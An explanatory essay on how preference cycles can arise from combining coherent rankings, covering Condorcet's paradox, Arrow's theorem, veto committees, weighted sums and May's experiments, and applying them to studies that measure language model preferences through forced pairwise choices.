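# Preference cycles from combining coherent subagents or personas

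## What is a preference cycle, and how can coherent rankings produce one?

A chooser has a preference cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists have looked for such cycles in people for decades, and more recently researchers have found them in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an example from gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They repeatedly asked the model which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, so no single ranking from most to least expendable fits all three answers.

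A preference cycle can come from a fault in the chooser, but voting theory shows that it can also come from combining coherent rankings. If several people each rank the options consistently and then vote on every pair, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Language models learn from text written by millions of people who disagree with one another, so it is worth asking whether their cycles arise in a similar way.

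### Preference, transitivity and utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference compares one item with another, whereas calling something good evaluates that item alone. Choice theory usually requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that meet both conditions form a coherent ranking, a single list from best to worst.

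With three options and no ties, there are three pairs to compare and two possible answers for each, which gives eight possible sets of answers. Six of these match the six ways to rank three options. The other two are cycles. In one, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and the other reverses each preference. A chooser that flipped a fair coin for every pair would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so observing a single cycle is weak evidence of anything.

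If a chooser has a strict preference between every pair of options, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, which is why researchers focus so much on triples. Suppose the chooser prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If they prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If they prefer A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

A utility function u gives each option A a number u(A), with the higher number going to the preferred option. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) calls a decision process rational if some utility function describes its responses well. A preference cycle rules out such a function, as a three-line proof shows.

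- Preferring A to B requires u(A) > u(B).
- Preferring B to C requires u(B) > u(C), and so u(A) > u(C).
- Preferring C to A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts the line above.

The argument uses only the order of the numbers, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't help. Conversely, any coherent ranking of finitely many options can be turned into a utility function by assigning 1 to the last option, 2 to the one above it, and so on. So for a finite set, having a coherent ranking is equivalent to having a utility function.

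Someone with cyclic preferences also has no best option among the three, because they would prefer another option to each one. Decision theorists commonly add that such a person would pay a little for every swap around the cycle and end up with the option they started with, but poorer. This is called a "money pump" (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). But Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases.

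### Three consistent voters, one inconsistent majority

Suppose a committee of three has to hire one of three candidates and decides by majority vote on each pair. Its members rank the candidates as follows.

| | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Voter 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | no ranking fits | A | B | C |

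A beats B by two votes to one because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, with the support of voters 1 and 2. A person with a coherent ranking who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. But the committee chooses C over A, again by two to one, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer C.

No committee member has made a mistake. Each voter's row follows from that voter's list, which is complete and transitive. The majority is a different pair of voters in each comparison, so every voter is in the minority exactly once. No member gave the full set of answers in the bottom row, and none could have without abandoning their ranking.

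The cycle also leaves the committee with no favourite to hire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* contrasts this with the position of each voter, who can simply pick a favourite. Whichever candidate the committee hires, two of its three members would have preferred the same other candidate. The committee could vote on one pair first and then set the winner against the remaining candidate, but the order of the votes would then decide who is hired. Starting with A against B ends with C in the job, starting with B against C ends with A, and starting with C against A ends with B.

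Cycles can also occur with many voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example with three equal groups in place of three people, so each majority is two-thirds of the population. Whether a cycle occurs depends more on the particular rankings. If voter 3 switches to the order C, B, A, then B beats both rivals, C beats A, and the majority has a coherent ranking. With three voters and three candidates, there are 216 ways to assign the rankings, and only 12 of them, or about one in eighteen, give a cycle, so most disagreements don't produce one.

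This result is called Condorcet's paradox, and the loop is called a "majority cycle" or "Condorcet cycle". The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785, in a long essay on the mathematics of majority decisions. McLean and London (1992) point out in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting* that he did not use the three-voter version above. They also trace the word "cycle" to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who used it in 1876 after independently working out much of the theory. Social choice theory became an established discipline only in the 1950s, with the work of Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem extends the problem well beyond majority voting.

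Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Majorcan theologian, has a good claim to the method of pairwise voting, but it was Condorcet, five centuries later, who discovered that it can produce cycles. Llull proposed that clergy choose their superiors by comparing the candidates two at a time. The earliest of his schemes, first published by Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, compares 16 candidates in 120 pairs and awards a point for each win. Chawla and colleagues cite that paper when they credit Llull with the argument that voting can turn transitive preferences into intransitive ones. The paper does contain a three-voter cycle, but the example is a modern illustration, not Llull's own. In 1299 Llull moved to a knockout procedure, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. This procedure skips most of the pairs, so it could never have exposed a cycle. McLean,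 Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, take this backward step as a sign that he hadn't noticed the problem.

### How researchers ask a language model what it prefers

The standard method is a forced choice. The researcher describes two options, tells the model to name one, and records the answer. The researcher then presents the next pair, usually in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

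Song and colleagues did this with gambles from older experiments on people. One gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neither gamble in a pair is the correct choice, so the answers are useful evidence of preference. The team tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models and restricted each reply to a single token, the small unit of text that a model generates at each step, because some models otherwise rambled. Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items, including jokes ("Which joke is funnier?") and potential crash victims, and asked seven models about all 1,225 possible pairs in each set.

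Researchers ask a language model about each pair of options many times because its answer can vary. The model normally draws each piece of its reply at random from a range of likely continuations, so it may choose one option on one occasion and the other on the next. Small changes in presentation can also change the answer. Song and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders under ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws), which gave twenty answers per pair in each of six formats. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording and the order, and labelled the options at random in case a model favoured a particular label, such as the letter A.

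The share of these repetitions in which the model picks A over B estimates its choice probability for that pair. If it picks A 14 times out of 20, the estimate is 0.7. Transitivity is defined for definite preferences, so testing it requires a rule for converting choice probabilities into preferences. The simplest rule counts A as preferred to B when the model picks A more than half the time. Under this rule, a model's choices cycle when the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C, and C over A all exceed one half.

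Forced choices make a model's preferences complete by design, because the model must name an option even when it leans neither way. Chawla and colleagues remark that models facing hard ethical questions often refuse to choose or announce that they are picking at random. Song and colleagues say that they are measuring the structure of the output, however the model generates it, and Chawla and colleagues mean only that the model behaves *as if* its answers came from one or more rankings. Neither team claims to have found wants or feelings inside the model.

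### One chooser or several?

To carry the voting story over to a language model, one needs candidates for the voters. Three words come up repeatedly.

A persona is a character, with its own traits and preferences, that a language model can simulate. If you ask a model to answer as a thrifty pensioner and then as a professional gambler, the two characters may well rank the Llama gambles differently.

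A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. For example, a tendency to side with the user would affect the answer when the user has just voiced an opinion, but not when the user asks for a square root.

"Subagent" is the broadest of the terms. It covers any part of a larger system that an analyst models as having its own preferences. For example, it is often useful to describe a company's sales department as wanting more orders, even though the company signs the contracts. An analyst could also model a persona or a shard as a subagent, but the label doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking. A shard that bears on only one kind of question may favour neither option in most pairs, and then it has no complete ranking to contribute.

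The outcome also depends on the combining rule, which turns the preferences of the parts into a single choice. The committee used majority voting. Other possible rules include unanimity, a weighted sum, and a random draw that lets one part decide alone.

When a model's choices cycle, then, there are two broad ways to read the result.

One explanation is that a single chooser is failing. In the mildest version, the model has one coherent ranking but applies it unreliably, so random errors sometimes push C ahead of A when the two are close. Chawla and colleagues describe one underlying ranking plus noise as the usual assumption in research on language models. In a more serious version, the chooser has no underlying ranking. For example, it might go by the prize when two gambles have nearly equal chances of winning, and by the chance of winning when the gap is wide. In the list above, this chooser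 takes the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one, that one over the next, and so on down to $4.00, but then takes the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one because 11 in 24 is clearly better than 7 in 24. The same cycle appears every time, and it comes from a single rule that changes its criterion from pair to pair.

The other explanation is that the cycle comes from combining several coherent rankings. Suppose a model answers each question using one of the three rankings in the committee example, chosen at random. Two of the three rankings put A above B, so the model picks A over B two-thirds of the time. It picks B over C equally often, and C over A equally often. Each answer agrees with a coherent ranking, but the totals form a cycle. If a majority vote of the three rankings decided each answer instead, the cycle would be the same but the choice probabilities would rise from two-thirds to one. Chawla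 and colleagues favour the explanation based on several rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", and their 2026 experiments compare it with the single noisy ranking.

A researcher sees only the tally of answers, not how they were produced. Suppose A is chosen over B in 14 of 20 answers, B over C in 13, and C over A in 13. A single noisy ranking could produce these counts by chance, and so could drawing at random among three fixed rankings.

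## Which ways of combining coherent parts produce cycles?

Whether coherent members produce a cycle depends on the rule for combining their rankings as well as on the rankings. The hiring committee's rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, produce a cycle under majority voting. If the committee instead draws one member by lot and lets that member answer every question, the answers form a coherent ranking. If each member gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, every candidate gets 3 points and the result is a three-way tie.

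### Majority voting

The usual benchmark for how often majorities cycle is "impartial culture", the assumption that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, independently of the others. The earlier figure of 1 in 18 (5.6 per cent) for three voters and three options assumes this. With three options, the chance rises towards about 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows.

That limit comes from a comparison with coin flips. Coins cycle a quarter of the time, but their flips are independent, and one voter's answers to the three questions are not. Score each voter +1 for yes and −1 for no on "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?". Across the six possible rankings, the scores on any two of these questions have a correlation of −1/3. With very many voters, the three totals behave like normally distributed variables with the same correlation. A cycle occurs when all three totals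 have the same sign, and the chance of that is

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

So a large crowd of coherent voters with random rankings cycles about a third as often as a coin-flipper does.

These odds are for a single triple of options, but each of the 50-item sets that Chawla and colleagues used contains 19,600 triples. If three voters ranked 50 items at random, about 1,090 triples would cycle on average. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more voters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. Their voters are the people whose judgements developers use to train language models. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle.

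Liu and colleagues consider impartial culture often unrealistic, and their proof also covers the Luce model, in which more attractive options tend to finish higher in everyone's ranking. But the parts of one language model all come from the same training, and their rankings may agree far more than random ones would, so the figures above are a benchmark rather than a forecast for language models.

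### When a majority cannot cycle

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, such as from left to right in politics or from cheap to expensive. Preferences are single-peaked if a voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing a temperature for their porridge. From best to worst, Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, while Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold. The majority therefore has a coherent ranking, which is the same as Baby's. Black proved that with an odd number of voters the winner is always the favourite of the median voter,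 the one with as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

Majority voting over three options cannot produce a cycle if all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same ordering, because such voters never rank the middle option last. In a cycle, one majority would prefer some option A to the middle option, and another majority would prefer the remaining option B to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter would prefer B to A and A to the middle option, ranking the middle option last.

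Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the hiring committee fails Black's condition in any ordering of the candidates. Every candidate is some voter's last choice, including whichever one is placed in the middle. When voter 3 switched to the order C, B, A in the earlier variation, nobody ranked B last, and the cycle disappeared.

With an even number of voters, ties can still make majority preferences intransitive. For example, two voters might rank three options CAB and BCA, which are single-peaked orders with C in the middle. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A. This isn't a cycle of strict preferences, because only the preference for C over A is strict.

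The gambles that Song and colleagues gave the Llama models can be ordered from a larger prize with a smaller chance to a smaller prize with a larger chance. Black's result implies that if every persona had a favourite balance between the two and liked gambles less the further they were from it, majority preferences among the personas could not cycle, so a steady cycle over these gambles would need some other explanation. Jokes have no obvious order like this, so majority cycles are easier to imagine among them.

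### Unanimity with a default

Another way to combine parts is to give each a veto. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth centers his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) on a committee that keeps what it has unless every member agrees to a change.

His example is a pizza order. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. Both will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But if they have a mushroom pizza, the member who wants mushrooms blocks a swap to pepperoni, and if they have a pepperoni pizza, the other member blocks a swap to mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has.

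This is different from indifference. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, calls it a "preferential gap" and tests for it by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be torn after a small rise in the accountant's salary. The pizza committee has a preferential gap because a slightly better mushroom pizza still lacks pepperoni.

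A veto committee's preferences can have gaps but not cycles. The committee accepts a swap only if no member loses and at least one gains, so every accepted swap raises the sum of the members' utilities. A series of swaps that ended where it started would leave that sum unchanged. Wentworth also argued the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. The smallest number of members that suffices is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizza example.

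Some apparent inconsistencies disappear once an observer considers history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The two preferences conflict only if one treats "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as the same option. Researchers who start a fresh conversation for each pair of options keep most of this kind of history out of their data.

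In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, gives two men, John and David, the following utilities.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Each agrees to give up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. If both give up their vetoes for certain, the pair has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni,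 anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

They also list weaknesses in their argument. John and David might expect different offers, in which case there may be no contract that suits them both. The two men also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from a short-sighted use of the veto. If the committee can see that an anchovy pizza will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can accept the anchovy as a step toward the pepperoni without needing a contract. If it can't see this, it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that a committee may plan ahead and still not know which offers are coming. Thornley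 proposed treating an uncertain offer as a gamble and comparing it with the other options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's view and offers theorems to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not pursue strictly dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse by its own preferences than another plan available to it.

The committee ends up with a full ranking if Wentworth and Lorell are correct, and leaves some pairs of options unranked if Thornley is, but this disagreement matters little for preference cycles.

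A cycle can appear, though, if something outside the committee settles the pairs its members disagree on, as happens in forced-choice experiments. Suppose John and David must choose one pizza from every pair. They agree on pepperoni over mushroom but disagree about mushroom against anchovy and anchovy against pepperoni. If they flip a coin for each disagreement, then a quarter of the time they will choose mushroom over anchovy and anchovy over pepperoni, which completes a cycle. The same thing would happen if they settled disagreements by taking the first option listed, and the researcher listed mushroom before anchovy and anchovy before pepperoni.

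Treating a gap as a tie also produces cycles when the options are gambles. Thornley points out that cycles arise if you prefer any gamble that is better in some outcomes and equal or separated by a gap in all the others. Here is an example with three of the pizzas and one roll of a die.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | pepperoni | anchovy | mushroom |
| Gamble Y | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy |
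| Gamble Z | anchovy | mushroom | pepperoni |

On a roll of 1 or 2, X gives pepperoni and Y gives mushroom, and on every other roll there is a gap between them. So this principle favours X over Y. By the same reasoning it favours Y over Z and Z over X, although all three gambles offer the same pizzas with the same chances.

### A weighted sum

Suppose instead that each part assigns a utility to every option, and the system multiplies each part's utilities by a fixed weight, adds them up and picks the option with the higher total. The totals are a utility function for the whole system, so its choices can't cycle.

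With equal weights, John and David's totals are 8 for sausage, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy, 3 for mushroom and 0 for cheese. They get the same ranking by giving up both vetoes. Adding up the hiring committee's 2, 1 and 0 points is also a weighted sum, which is why the committee ended in a tie.

The difficulty with a weighted sum is that its ranking depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. Multiplying all of David's numbers by three doesn't change the preferences they describe, including his preferences between gambles, but it brings anchovy's total to 10 and pepperoni's to 9, which changes the pair's ranking. Using a weighted sum therefore requires deciding how much of John's utility is worth a unit of David's. Kenneth Arrow thought adding up different people's utilities made no sense, because nothing settles how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's.

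The economist John Harsanyi defended weighted sums in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem assumes that each member of a group follows expected utility theory, which means that outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, so that the member always chooses the gamble with the higher average utility. It also assumes that the group's preferences have this form and respect unanimous agreement among the members. If these assumptions hold, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

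Harsanyi saw his theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that the economist Amartya Sen later objected that it had little relevance to social ethics. Harsanyi also assumed that the group's preferences are coherent, so his theorem describes the form that coherent group preferences must take but gives no reason to expect a group to have them. It also doesn't guarantee every member a real say, since, as one commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* noted, following John and ignoring David still counts as a weighted sum.

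### A random draw

A system can also pick one part at random and let it decide alone. The system's choices are as coherent as that part's ranking for as long as the part stays in charge.

Suppose one of the committee's three rankings is drawn at random, with equal chances. If the same ranking answers all three questions, the answers never form a cycle. If a new ranking is drawn before each question, each choice around the cycle has the two-thirds probability given earlier. All three choices then occur together 8 times in 27, and all three reverse choices, which also form a cycle, occur once in 27. A single pass through the questions therefore gives a cycle one time in three, compared with one time in four if a coin flip decided each answer.

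Both procedures give choice probabilities of two-thirds, so a researcher who tallies each pair separately can't tell them apart. Asking about each pair in a fresh conversation makes this worse, because a part that controls a whole conversation then answers only one question.

### Letting the question decide which part answers

Two parts are enough to produce a cycle if the question determines which one answers. Suppose one part ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other ranks them C, B, A. The first part answers two of the questions, choosing A over B and B over C. The second answers the remaining question, choosing C over A. Together these choices form a cycle that is the same every time, even though each choice follows a coherent ranking.

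Majority voting can't produce a cycle with two voters, because a majority of two is both of them, and two coherent voters who both prefer A to B and B to C also both prefer A to C. Black's condition doesn't prevent cycles under other ways of combining preferences, because the orderings ABC and CBA can produce one even though both are single-peaked with B in the middle.

This could easily happen with the gambles from the Llama experiments, because ranking them by prize gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the chance of winning. One could therefore describe the earlier example, a single chooser that keeps changing its criterion, as two coherent parts and a switch, and the answers would be identical.

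Shard theory suggests a combining rule of this sort. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out the theory in 2022, mainly to explain how people acquire their values. In their account, rewards strengthen the mental processes that led to them, and over time this leaves a person with many shards, each tied to situations like the ones that formed it. If different questions activate different shards, then which shards shape an answer depends partly on the question.

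But several shards can be active at once, so a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation may be a more accurate model. A weighted sum can't produce cycles if its weights are fixed, but it can if they change from one choice to the next. Suppose one shard gives A, B and C the utilities 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 2. If the first shard has 60 per cent of the weight when the choice is between A and B or between B and C, A beats B by 1.2 to 1, and B beats C by 1 to 0.8. If its weight drops to 40 per cent when the choice is between C and A, C beats A by 1.2 to 0.8, which completes the cycle.

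### What Arrow's theorem adds

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn every possible set of individual rankings into an acceptable group ranking. He required the rule to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in modern form.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible list of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- **Social ordering:** the group's preferences are always complete and transitive, though they may include ties.
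- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose strict preferences the group shares whatever everyone else prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if everyone compares x and y in the same way in two lists of rankings, the group also compares x and y in the same way in both.

Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. The combining rules above fall short in different places.

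| Combining rule | Can it cycle? | Where it departs from Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Yes | Social ordering |
| Unanimity with a default | No | Social ordering, because of gaps |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | No | Uses utilities as well as rankings |
| Random draw | Only with a new draw between questions | Each draw makes one part a dictator |
| Question decides which part answers | Yes | Social ordering |

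Allan Gibbard showed that if a group's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are "oligarchies", which are closely related to unanimity. The group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and every oligarch can block a strict preference that goes against their own. The pizza committee is an oligarchy to which everyone belongs, if we record its gaps as indifference.

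A points system based on rankings alone stays within Arrow's framework, but it breaks independence. Suppose two voters rank the options ABC and one ranks them BCA. With 2, 1 and 0 points, A and B tie on 4. If the third voter switches to BAC, A leads B by 5 to 4, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that combining coherent parts usually produces a cycle, or that a rule which fails must fail by cycling. It concerns rules that must work for any rankings the parts might have. Arrow required this because he was thinking of a society that chooses its procedure before it knows what its members will prefer. If a system has a few parts with settled rankings, the theorem doesn't prevent it from combining those rankings coherently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's condition requires variety in how people rank one fixed set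 of options, not variety in the options themselves. So a language model doesn't meet the condition just because it has to deal with jokes, gambles and crash victims.

In 1976, Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published versions of the theorem for a single list of rankings. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires that if each individual ranks x against y the same way as z against w, the group must do so too. Majority voting can produce cycles even though it is neutral. Choosing which part answers based on the question is not neutral, because the ABC and CBA parts disagree about A and B in the same way as they do about A and C, yet A beats B and loses to C.

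## Can one person's cycle be a vote among parts, and does that explain too much?

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May suggested that one person's preferences can cycle for the same reason a committee's can. The person compares two options on several criteria and prefers the one that is better on most of them. But anyone who can choose the criteria after seeing the person's choices can explain any cycle this way.

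### Three marriage partners

May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately. Part of his evidence was an informal experiment in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, after telling them how the partners compared in three respects (described in Moscati 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*).

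| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A | B | C |
| Looks | B | C | A |
| Wealth | C | A | B |

These three rankings match the hiring committee's. The students saw two partners at a time and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27 per cent, chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each of these choices favors the partner who is ahead on two of the three criteria, so May explained the cycles as majority rule among the criteria.

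All 17 students whose preferences formed a cycle went in the direction that majority rule predicts. If all 62 students had flipped coins, about eight would have gone that way, and the chance of 17 or more is roughly one in 800. The overall rate of cycles, 27 per cent, is barely above the 25 per cent that coin flips would give, but coin flips would produce cycles in both directions equally often.

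The other 45 students had the same information and did not cycle. A student who cared only about intelligence would have ranked the partners A, B, C, and one who weighed the size of the differences could have reached any ranking. So majority rule describes some of the students at best, and May's explanation is incomplete without an account of why those students used it when most did not.

May's voters are criteria, not agents. Wealth, for example, is a standard that the student applies. It has no wishes and, unlike John and David, can't sign a contract to give up a veto. The explanation requires only that a student compare two partners in each respect and count the wins. A language model could produce a cycle in the same way without simulating any personas.

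The voters need not be anything in the chooser's mind. Consider three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes.

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 |

If the gambles are independent, A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. There are 27 possible combinations of prizes, and the gambles can be ranked by what they pay in each one. Someone who always takes the gamble that is likelier to pay more therefore agrees with the majority of these rankings on every pair, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries around this effect, which they call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. They found that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference over such lotteries, even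 after allowing for explanations in which people have transitive preferences but choose inconsistently.

### Do the same cycles come back?

The sociologist Arnold Rose thought most cycles in experiments of this kind were accidents. Moscati reports that in Rose's 1957 study, 74 students ranked 13 crimes by seriousness and then picked the more serious crime in every possible pair, again with no option to call a tie. They repeated this two months later. Rose counted 341 intransitive patterns in the first session and 336 in the second, and only three students had none.

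But more than 90 per cent of the cycles from the first session did not reappear in the second, and Rose put them down to carelessness. The cycles that did reappear involved crimes that the students had placed close together in their initial rankings. He took this to mean that the students were indifferent between these crimes and chose at random when forced to choose.

A majority vote among stable criteria should produce the same cycle two months later, so Rose's results count against that explanation for most of his students' cycles. They are weaker evidence about the cycles May found, because May arranged his options to make the criteria conflict and Rose did not choose the crimes in his study that way. Repeating May's questions would have shown whether the same 17 students cycled again.

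The economist Andreas Papandreou presented another experiment at the same Chicago meeting as May. Over six sittings, 18 students chose between bundles of four tickets, such as three basketball games and one symphony concert, or two of each. At least 704 of the 810 cases were compatible with a probabilistic form of transitivity. May's explanation fits this result too. If the students judged a bundle only by how much basketball and how much music it offered, they had two criteria, and majority voting between two criteria can't produce a cycle.

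### The individual as a collective

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) took the comparison between a person and a committee further in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. They considered a person who ranks the same options from several points of view and must combine the rankings into one. Arrow's theorem then applies to the person as it does to a society. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Gregory Kavka (1991) argued that individual and collective choice have much the same structure, so someone with conflicting criteria can run into the difficulties that make group decisions hard.

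Arrow's doubts about weighted sums concerned comparisons between people, but a student choosing a marriage partner may well be able to say how much money would make up for a given lack of wit, and can then use a weighted sum to avoid cycles. Arrow's theorem is a problem only for people who have no information beyond rankings, or who ignore the other information they have.

The political scientist Hannu Nurmi thinks one person's preferences can reasonably form a cycle. *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* imagines comparing three universities on publications, teaching and outside influence, with rankings that again match the hiring committee's. If the three criteria matter about equally, Nurmi argues, it is natural to prefer whichever of any two universities does better on two of the criteria, even though this leads to a cycle.

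### Every pattern is some majority's preference

May could point to the rankings behind his students' choices because he had supplied them. Researchers usually have only the choices and must infer the voters from them. Finding voters who fit the choices means little, because majority voting can produce "any preference pattern whatsoever", as McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. For any finite set of options and any choice of winner for each pair, there is a group of voters, each with a coherent ranking, whose majority picks exactly those winners.

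The proof constructs the group by adding two voters for every pair. Suppose there are four options and A is supposed to beat B. The two voters have these rankings:

- A, B, C, D
- D, C, A, B

For each pair of options, suppose we call the intended winner A and the loser B, and add two voters. One ranks A first, B second and the others in any order. The other ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both voters prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Once every pair has its own two voters, the intended winner of each pair wins by two votes.

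The construction uses two voters for each pair of options, so four options, which form six pairs, need 12 voters, and n options need n(n − 1). For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, it gives ABC and CAB for the first pair, BCA and ABC for the second, and CAB and BCA for the third. These six rankings are the hiring committee's, with each member counted twice.

For the 50 jokes or crash victims that Chawla and colleagues used, this method needs 2,450 voters, who would decide every pair by 1,226 votes to 1,224. *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* credits Stearns with a later construction that needs only as many voters as there are options. Some group of coherent voters could produce any set of strict pairwise choices, including ones made by flipping coins, so it is no discovery that such a group could have produced a model's choices.

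The same problem affects beliefs. In *Incoherent majorities*, Nehring and Pivato (2010) studied voters who each hold logically consistent views on a set of connected propositions and take a majority vote on each one. Nehring and Pivato showed that, for a variety of such sets, the majority can end up with any combination of views, however contradictory. A vote among hidden parts could therefore explain many of a chatbot's contradictions as easily as its cycles.

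### One list for each question

If the question decides which part answers, two parts are enough to explain any set of pairwise choices the model could make. One part can rank the 50 jokes in any order, and the other can rank them in the reverse order. For each pair, one of the two parts ranks the model's choice higher, so the question can be assigned to that part.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which someone chooses from menus of every size. They let the ranking vary from menu to menu and looked for the smallest number of rankings that could explain all the choices. With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough.

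To see why, take an option B that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, write a ranking with that option first and B second, which makes N − 1 rankings. If the person chooses something other than B from a menu, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If they choose B, the menu must lack at least one option, and the ranking headed by a missing option puts B above everything else on the menu.

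Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. The number of rankings needed therefore has some value as evidence. If two rankings explain a person's choices from a large set of menus, the explanation is informative, because arbitrary choices would almost never allow it. An explanation that takes nearly as many rankings as there are options is close to worthless.

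Kalai and colleagues' example of a good explanation is a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking fits these choices, but two do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation appeals only partly because it uses few rankings, and also because one can state in a few words when each applies.

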